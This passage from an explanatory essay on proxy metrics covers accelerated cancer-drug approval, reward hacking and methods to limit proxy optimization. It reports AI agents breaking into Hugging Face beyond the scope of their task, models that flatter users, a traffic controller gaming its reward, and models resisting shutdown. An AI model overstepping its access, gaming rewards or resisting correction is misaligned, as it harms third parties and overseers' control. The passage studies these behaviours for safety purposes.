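where *δ* is the weight on the second period. Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 2, *μ* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.9. The first period loses 0.2 on average, but the 40 percent chance of going on to use a safe technology is worth 0.36. Full adoption is then worthwhile even though the technology is probably harmful, because it is the only way to find out.

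The answer changes if nobody can reverse adoption. For a first-period scale *x* between 0 and 1, the expected value works out to

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)·*x*(1 − *x*),

provided that people adopt fully in the second period unless they have seen harm. The last term is the value of learning. It is zero with no adoption, because nobody learns anything, and zero with full adoption, because people can no longer use what they learn. If *μ* is 0.5, the first term vanishes and the best choice is to adopt at half scale.

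The council faces the same problem if only real use can reveal whether residents will coach one another. Suppose the council could not remove the score until five years after adopting it. Adopting the score now yields 40, while waiting a year and then adopting it yields only 33, because the council learns nothing during that year. But the council could let the score decide a tenth of the budget for one year. If that is enough to expose the coaching, the expected result is 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 10, or about 61. When a proxy can only be tested in real use, that is a good reason to start using it on a small scale, but not to give it full authority.

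### Approving cancer drugs before the survival data

US drug regulators have long accepted proxies on the promise of a later test. In 1992, the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and meet an unmet need. A company only has to show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, but it must run a confirmatory trial after approval. The FDA can then convert the approval to a regular one, or the drug can lose its approval for that use.

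The initial evidence is usually limited. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined 133 cancer approvals that had been either converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The main trials had a median of 130 patients. For 90 of the approvals, the main trial had no comparison group, and for 112, its primary measure was the response rate, roughly the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount.

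Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained by not having to wait. They studied 90 indications (uses of a drug for a particular disease) that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people on Medicare received each drug before its approval was converted to regular approval or withdrawn, or before the end of 2020. They then used survival results from clinical trials to model these patients' survival to the end of 2022.

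An estimated 178,708 patients got early access, and together they gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. Most of the gain (68.4 percent) came from three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer. For 41 of the 90 indications, the estimated gain was zero, and for four it was negative. The table groups the indications by what trials had shown about survival by November 2024.

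| Evidence on survival | Indications | Patients with early access | Extra Medicare spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 27 | 80,885 (45.3%) | $6.7 billion |
| No benefit | 30 | 86,085 (48.2%) | $11.9 billion |
| Unknown | 33 | 11,738 (6.5%) | $1.4 billion |

Medicare spent an extra $263,371 for each year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly treat as good value. The figure was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

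These estimates depend on several assumptions. Naci and colleagues worked out which disease each drug was treating from the claims of a single large insurer. They counted any survival advantage in a trial, even one that chance could explain, which may have inflated the gains. They left out side effects, which would reduce the benefits, and improvements in quality of life, which would increase them but are rare among new cancer drugs. An industry-funded study of the United States as a whole put the gain at 263,000 life years, but it excluded 47 percent of eligible indications and drew some of its survival results from nonrandomized studies.

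The breast cancer results show how slow removal of drugs without evidence of a benefit can undo the benefits of early access. Three of the six indications had evidence of a survival benefit, but they spent an average of 16.3 months under accelerated approval, while the other three spent 36.4 months. In total, 31,245 patients gained only 1,648 years of life, an average of less than three weeks each.

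In the model's terms, *τ* was about 16 months and *L* about 36. With even odds that a drug works, early access is worthwhile only if the monthly benefit of a good drug is more than 2.2 times the monthly harm of a bad one. Six indications are too few to establish a general rule, but the mechanism does not depend on breast cancer. Early access ends when there is strong evidence that a drug works, and it tends to last longer when the evidence is weak or the drug fails.

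### What became of the promised trials

Tibau and colleagues report that, of the 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval by August 2024. Another 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

The timing of the confirmatory trial seems to matter a great deal. Among indications that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. The two groups overlapped considerably, and companies were not assigned to them at random, so an early start may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect such a difference, since a company that already sells its drug has less reason to hurry. Naci and colleagues add that prices do not rise when a confirmatory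 trial shows that patients live longer, so a company can lose its market by running the trial but gains little from a good result.

Some trials never produce an answer. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues, 2025) found that ten of 15 accelerated approvals for these cancers were still pending in January 2025. It also describes infigratinib, which the FDA approved in 2021 for some bile duct cancers after tumors shrank in 23 percent of patients. The company later asked to withdraw the drug because it had trouble enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial, so nobody learned whether the drug extended life. In the larger sample, 9 of the 31 withdrawals happened because confirmatory data were missing, and 12 happened because the drug had shown no benefit.

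A confirmatory trial can also finish on time without checking the outcome that the surrogate is meant to predict. According to Naci and colleagues, the confirmatory trials for more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again. A drug approved for shrinking tumors might be converted to regular approval for delaying their growth. Of the 51 indications in their study that the FDA converted, 25 had evidence of longer survival. The other 26 were converted on surrogate results, including 15 for which the available evidence showed no survival benefit. Counting conversions therefore makes the original surrogates look more reliable than they were.

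Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, examined all 392 US cancer drug approvals from 2006 to January 2023, both accelerated and regular. Researchers later tested survival for 147 of the drugs approved on a surrogate, and 38 of these (26 percent) showed a benefit. Some of the other 109 may also extend life, because a trial can miss a real benefit if it is too small or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. But this record gives a regulator little support for assuming a 70 percent chance that a typical surrogate result will lead to longer life.

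### What each side can take from the drug record

Supporters of early approval can point to tens of thousands of years of life that patients would have lost by waiting. These gains are concentrated in a few drugs, but that alone does not count against the pathway. If a few drugs do enormous good and most do little or no harm, a regulator can be wrong about most approvals and still help patients overall. The model leaves this out because it uses a single value of *g*, which makes every success equally large.

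Supporters of delay can reply that more than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and that the problem was getting worse. In 2020, 25.8 percent of patients with early access received drugs for uses that later lost approval, compared with 17 percent over the whole period. Waiting for trial results should also take the least time for the drugs that do the most good, because a trial needs fewer patients to detect a large effect.

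Regulators can also treat drugs differently. Tibau and colleagues found that indications whose first trial rated low on a standard scale of clinical benefit had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. Drugs that target a specific genetic change in the tumor had about a quarter of the odds. A regulator could have used these signs to approve the most promising drugs early and ask for more evidence on the rest. The analysis was retrospective, so the same signs may predict withdrawal less well in future, especially if companies learn to design trials around the scale.

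The strongest lesson is that early approval with a firm deadline for removal seems better than either refusing early approval or continuing as before. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of a year of life fell by about a third, to $178,728. The FDA often gets confirmatory results late, even though it has a definite target, legal powers and a written promise from each company. A council or university that adopts a score with only a vague plan to review it will probably do worse.

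### Whether to hold back AI trained on narrow metrics

In October 2026, Acemoglu applied the case for delay to current AI systems in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. He argues that leading companies train their models too hard on imperfect measures, such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. He thinks this produces a "distorted intelligence" that cheats, flatters and gives wrong answers with confidence. His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same.

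Acemoglu suspects the damage spreads because companies keep adjusting the weights of one large model for tasks such as coding, legal work and mathematics. Each new metric might then distort the model's behavior in other areas in ways nobody can foresee. He compares such models to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, and says people should not rely on them until they are roadworthy. In the meantime, he favors simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that work only in clearly defined areas.

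The experiments on reward models and rubrics support his claim that training hard on a narrow score can make a model worse. His account of how the distortion spreads from one area to another is less certain, and he presents it as a suspicion. The break-in fits that account, but it would also fit a model that had learned to finish tasks by any means, without any interference between different kinds of training.

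Gans replied within days. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he accepts that the risks are real but objects that "walls on use" are "basically anti-experimentation". They would slow discovery and leave experiments to a small number of people. He argues that most present uses of AI would not exist if governments or companies had taken this approach from the start. He is optimistic that people can deal with harms as they appear, because they have learned to live with other people's distortions. He admits to some bias, since strict rules would probably exclude an AI startup he has an interest in.

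This objection is serious, because many faults in AI systems come to light only when large numbers of people use them. But in Gans's own model, the case for rapid adoption is strongest when people can reverse it, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but the version it restored, which was also too flattering, stayed in use for months. A company that retrains an agent after it has broken into someone else's computers still cannot undo the break-in.

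The comparison with people is also limited because a fault in a widely used model can appear in millions of conversations at once, while one dishonest employee harms one workplace. But a company can correct every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with its staff. The appropriate amount of caution therefore depends on how the model is used. If a model trained on approval ratings drafts emails that people read before sending, they can easily discard a bad draft. If the same model acts on its own on other people's systems, it may do permanent harm before anyone notices.

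Gans and Acemoglu disagree less than their exchange suggests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Gans had argued for small-scale experiments that would reveal harms while people could still limit the damage. Acemoglu would also let models work in narrow areas. They disagree mainly about whether a company must show that a model is safe before using it more widely, or may expand its use until someone shows that it is unsafe.

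## Ways to limit a proxy while it is being tested

A drug with accelerated approval can be sold while its confirmatory trial runs. A council or an AI company can likewise adopt a score provisionally while testing it, but must decide how strongly to optimize for it before the results arrive. It can stay close to behavior it already understands, stop optimizing early, correct or combine proxies as it goes, or treat the proxy as only a clue to what it wants. All of these require some knowledge of what the proxy is meant to measure, though usually less than a full outcome check would provide.

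### Staying close to familiar behavior

The designers of a traffic system might want shorter commutes but reward average speed, because fast traffic usually means short commutes. In a simulation, an AI system controlling a few self-driving cars among human drivers learned to block a highway on-ramp. Average speed rose because cars already on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramp never got onto the highway. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the problem had not shown up in ordinary traffic.

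A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy and the true reward can still differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. *Reward hacking* happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

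How far a new policy can safely depart from the base policy depends on *r*. For each situation and action, let *w* be how often the new policy produces it, divided by how often the base policy does. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of *w* under the new policy, minus 1. If the new policy raises the proxy by *m* standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

[*m* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*

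standard deviations. A developer can therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when *r* is higher.

The formula also applies to hiring. Suppose publication counts are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with quality. Selecting the top fraction *α* of candidates gives χ² = 1/*α* − 1. For the top 5 percent, χ² is 19 and the square root in the formula is 1.9. These candidates' counts average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, which is more than 1.9, so the formula guarantees that their average quality is no lower than that of the whole pool. For the top 1 percent, the square root is 4.3 but the average count is only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the hires might still be excellent. The department can work this out from its old records without knowing how the errors are distributed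 in the tail. But the guarantee covers only candidates like those in the records, so it no longer applies once people start splitting their work into more papers to get hired.

Laidlaw and his co-authors tested the penalty on five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The "usual penalty" is the one developers commonly use for chatbots, a KL penalty on actions. The "new penalty" uses χ² and covers both situations and actions.

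| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | New penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

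Without a penalty, optimization did worse than the base policy on every task. The insulin task shows why it matters that the penalty covers situations as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing both.

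Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and used the true reward to choose the best one, which produced these results. A developer still waiting for outcomes could not use the true reward and would have to set the strength from an estimate of *r*. The improvement was also small in the pandemic task, about a tenth of what training on the true reward achieved.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do well under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, this consistently gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. Both methods rule out reward hacking under the same condition, that *m* exceed the square root in the formula, but the newer one gives a sharper estimate of how bad the results could be. It still cannot assess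 anything truly new, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward might be where the base policy never goes.

A penalty on distance from the base policy suits outcomes that take a long time to appear, because it needs no new outcome data once training starts. However, it only protects against doing worse than the base policy, so it helps little if that policy is poor.

### Stopping before the target falls

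A developer can also let behavior change freely but stop the optimization early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy gets more reward the further it moves in that direction. Let *θ* be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the target.

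At first, optimization moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the target if *θ*, the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's, is less than 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along that edge, at some angle *φ* to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the target's direction is a further *θ* away, so the target falls if *φ* + *θ* exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos *φ* is less than sin *θ*. For a given change in behavior, the proxy rises at cos *φ* times its fastest possible rate, so the developer should stop when that fraction drops below sin *θ*. If *θ* could be as large as 30 degrees, this means stopping once the proxy rises at half its fastest rate.

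In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases from small simulated worlds, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule stops as soon as *any* target within the angle would fall, even if most would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

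The rule doesn't require outcomes during optimization, so a long delay in getting them does not make it fail. But somebody has to set an upper limit on *θ* beforehand, for example by asking experts to judge the true reward in a sample of cases. Setting the limit too high only stops optimization sooner than necessary, while setting it too low can make the result as bad as with no rule.

Neth proposes a simpler rule, which he calls "chill optimization". An institution optimizes for the best proxy it has, stops if things get worse, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. The institution only has to know whether the target is rising or falling, not by how much. The rule does not guarantee an improvement, since the first round may do harm. It also requires that the institution be free to stop. A law or contract may oblige it to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

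Slow outcomes are a much bigger problem for this rule. In the earlier tutoring example, results took a year to arrive, so a company following Neth's rule would stop only in week 73, when pupils' understanding was already about 2,400 units below its starting level. Suppose the company instead waits a year for results after every ten adjustments. Understanding is 300 units above its starting level after ten adjustments, 400 after twenty and 300 after thirty. The company sees the decline after about three and a half years and goes back to the version with twenty adjustments, and its pupils' understanding has never fallen below its starting level. If the company also keeps some pupils on the original program, it can tell whether a fall came from the adjustments or from something else, such as a bad flu season.

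### Repairing a proxy and combining several

Sometimes a proxy is wrong in only a few situations, and a developer can correct those without discarding the rest. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to the original reward. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
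2. Ask people to compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as an older system.
3. Adjust the correction to fit all the choices collected so far.

At first, the method leaves the proxy's scores mostly unchanged where they agree with people's choices. Where they disagree, it mainly lowers the score of the behavior people rejected, on the assumption that most proxies fail by scoring bad behavior too high. It relaxes both constraints in later rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

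On four of the tasks that Laidlaw's team used, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and the final policies outperformed the reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random, so unlike a distance penalty, it doesn't depend on a good reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people's choices contain no errors, reflect how far each course of behavior falls short of the best possible one, and cover everything either policy might do.

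The researchers used simulated choices instead of human ones in these experiments, generating them from the true reward, with some noise, after each course of behavior had finished. In the insulin task, each course lasted 5,760 simulated steps of treatment. A computer finishes these quickly, but a doctor comparing two real treatments would have to wait for the results or judge from early signs, which are themselves a proxy. Reward repair can therefore work only as fast as trustworthy judgments arrive. Training for much longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made performance worse, so a repaired proxy still needs a limit.

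Developers can also combine several reward models in an *ensemble* and reward only answers that all of them score highly. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 2, and another answer 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average, but a developer who goes by the lowest score will choose the second. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If all three have learned to give long answers high scores, a long, bad answer will still score highly. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still leave out something important if nobody can measure it.

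Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, in their model, changing the proxy can in principle lead to the best outcome. This requires the proxy to always include the features that currently matter most and least to true utility, while all the others stay fixed. Neth objects that anyone who could identify those features could already measure true utility and would hardly need a proxy.

### Making a measure harder to game

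Manheim describes several further options for institutions when people can learn how a measure works and plan around it. None comes with a mathematical guarantee, and they require a good idea of how people will respond. He suggests imagining in advance how people might game a measure, then changing it before they can.

*Diversification* means using several measures. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science and art, and even a rough measure of those subjects would reduce that pressure. But extra measures help little if they share a weakness, as when pupils can cheat on the tests in every subject.

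With *secrecy*, people know the goal but not the measure. A department might say that it rewards good research without revealing what it counts. This works best for a measure used only once, like a new exam each year, because once a measure is reused, people can eventually infer it from who gets rewarded. Managers may also leak the measure, especially if their own careers depend on the results.

*Choosing the measure afterwards* lets the department settle the weights after seeing what its members did, so it can ignore a count that people have obviously padded. However, feedback comes late, and members may suspect that the head of department chose the weights to favor friends. Manheim recommends leaving only part of the formula open, explaining the process in advance, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in it.

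With *randomization*, the department might announce four measures and pick one at random at the end of the year to decide a prize. Padding any one measure would then help only a quarter of the time. Some people will find a lottery unfair, and padding a measure is still worthwhile if it takes less effort than a quarter of the prize is worth. Rubric dropout applies a similar idea to AI training.

Randomization can also help an institution test its proxy. If a department randomly assigns different measures to different groups, it can later compare the groups' research and learn which measure did the most good. Keeping a measure secret can make gaming rarer, but it doesn't show whether the measure is valid. Secrecy may even hide a flaw, since a count that works while nobody knows about it may fail once people find out.

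An institution can also reward people for reaching a standard rather than for scoring as high as possible, which gives them less incentive to keep pushing their scores up. But people can treat a limit as a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim thinks crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

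The mildest option is to use a measure only for diagnosis. A department could use publication counts to find members who might need a mentor, without tying the counts to pay. Here too, people may come to give the measure more weight than anyone intended. The British government introduced a reading check for six-year-olds to find children who needed help, but Manheim says it quickly became a way to judge teachers and schools. He advises institutions to wait, or do without measurement-based incentives, until they have considered the alternatives. He warns that introducing a mediocre system prematurely is "often far worse" than leaving something unmanaged.

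### Treating a stated goal as evidence

The methods so far mostly take the proxy as given and limit what it can do. Inverse reward design instead infers what the designer probably meant by it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only grass, dirt and the target. In use, the robot encounters lava, which her reward does not cover. A robot that took the reward literally might drive through the lava.

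Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. The probability of choosing a given proxy is then proportional to

exp(*β* × true value of the behavior the proxy produces in training),

where *β* reflects how good the designer is at this task. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from Alice's choice to what she might have wanted. Any penalty or bonus for lava would have led to the same behavior on her maps, so her choice contains no information about lava. The robot should be confident about grass and uncertain about lava.

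The robot also has to be cautious. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 4 points, and the robot considers it equally likely that Alice values crossing lava at +5, 0 or −5. Crossing gains 4 points on average, so a robot that goes by averages will take the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case will go around, because crossing could lose 1 point.

In simulations, robots that combined this reasoning with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots had no built-in way to recognize lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. The task was much harder for every method when the robots first had to classify each square as grass, dirt or target, because they could then mistake lava for the target.

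The method can show that a proxy is being applied to cases its evidence doesn't cover before anyone suffers a bad outcome. For example, the head of department never intended the rule of hiring by publication count to cover a candidate who has published five times as much as any past member of the department. The sensible response is to read that candidate's papers instead of trusting the count.

Inverse reward design needs an accurate account of the situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that it also needs a prior, which is a set of possible true rewards with a probability for each. If the true reward isn't in the set, the robot can become confident in the wrong one. The 2017 model also assumes that designers make simple, unsystematic errors, but many proxies leave out the same things because those things are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell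 and colleagues note that a cautious robot would avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### Whether optimization itself needs a limit

Maier, Maier and David argue that nobody can predict where optimization will make a proxy fail, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit the model's size so that it cannot optimize beyond a certain point.

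The conclusion follows only if strong optimization has a breaking point and nobody can establish a safe range in advance. It also requires that passing the breaking point does damage that is hard to undo, and that developers can set a useful limit without knowing where that point is.

Maier and colleagues expect a breaking point by default because human preferences are complex and a proxy can go wrong in many ways at once. That is plausible, but about four in five cases in Karwowski's simulations showed no breaking point. The simulations used tiny worlds and random rewards, so they do not settle the question for large AI systems either.

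People may be unable to write their goals as a formula, but they can still judge examples, and those judgments are enough to estimate *r* or set a limit on *θ*. A developer can also stay short of the breaking point without finding it. The claim that nobody can find a safe range is therefore too strong. However, these estimates come from behavior people have already seen, so the argument for that claim is strongest for systems capable enough to do things nobody has tested.

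The claim of lasting damage depends on a further argument, that an AI agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents others from changing its aims. Maier and colleagues expect strong training to favor such behavior, so that a system with the wrong aims would resist correction and people might permanently lose control of it. They cite experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down, and acknowledge that critics dispute whether this tendency is inevitable. If the tendency is weak, developers who optimize too far can notice the problem and return to an earlier version. The mistake would still do some harm, but it would not justify a general limit on optimization.

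Nobody can tell whether the proposed safety margin is large enough without knowing where the breaking point is. Restricting a model's size doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the size.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also supports limiting a proxy. It proves that a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy is extraordinarily detailed. The proof applies only to fixed objectives that judge outcomes, not to objectives that developers keep repairing or that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. But developers have a strong reason to want outcome-based objectives, since they can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves. Finding a cure that nobody has thought of would also take behavior far from any base policy, so a strong penalty for departing from that policy might prevent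 the system from finding it.

A more workable limit would be for developers to optimize only slightly beyond the pressure at which they last checked outcomes, then check again before going further. The department could likewise hire from the top 5 percent by publication count, have outsiders read the new members' work after a few years, and only then decide whether to select more strictly. The proxy could still fail suddenly just past the tested range, so the steps should be smaller where a mistake would be harder to reverse.
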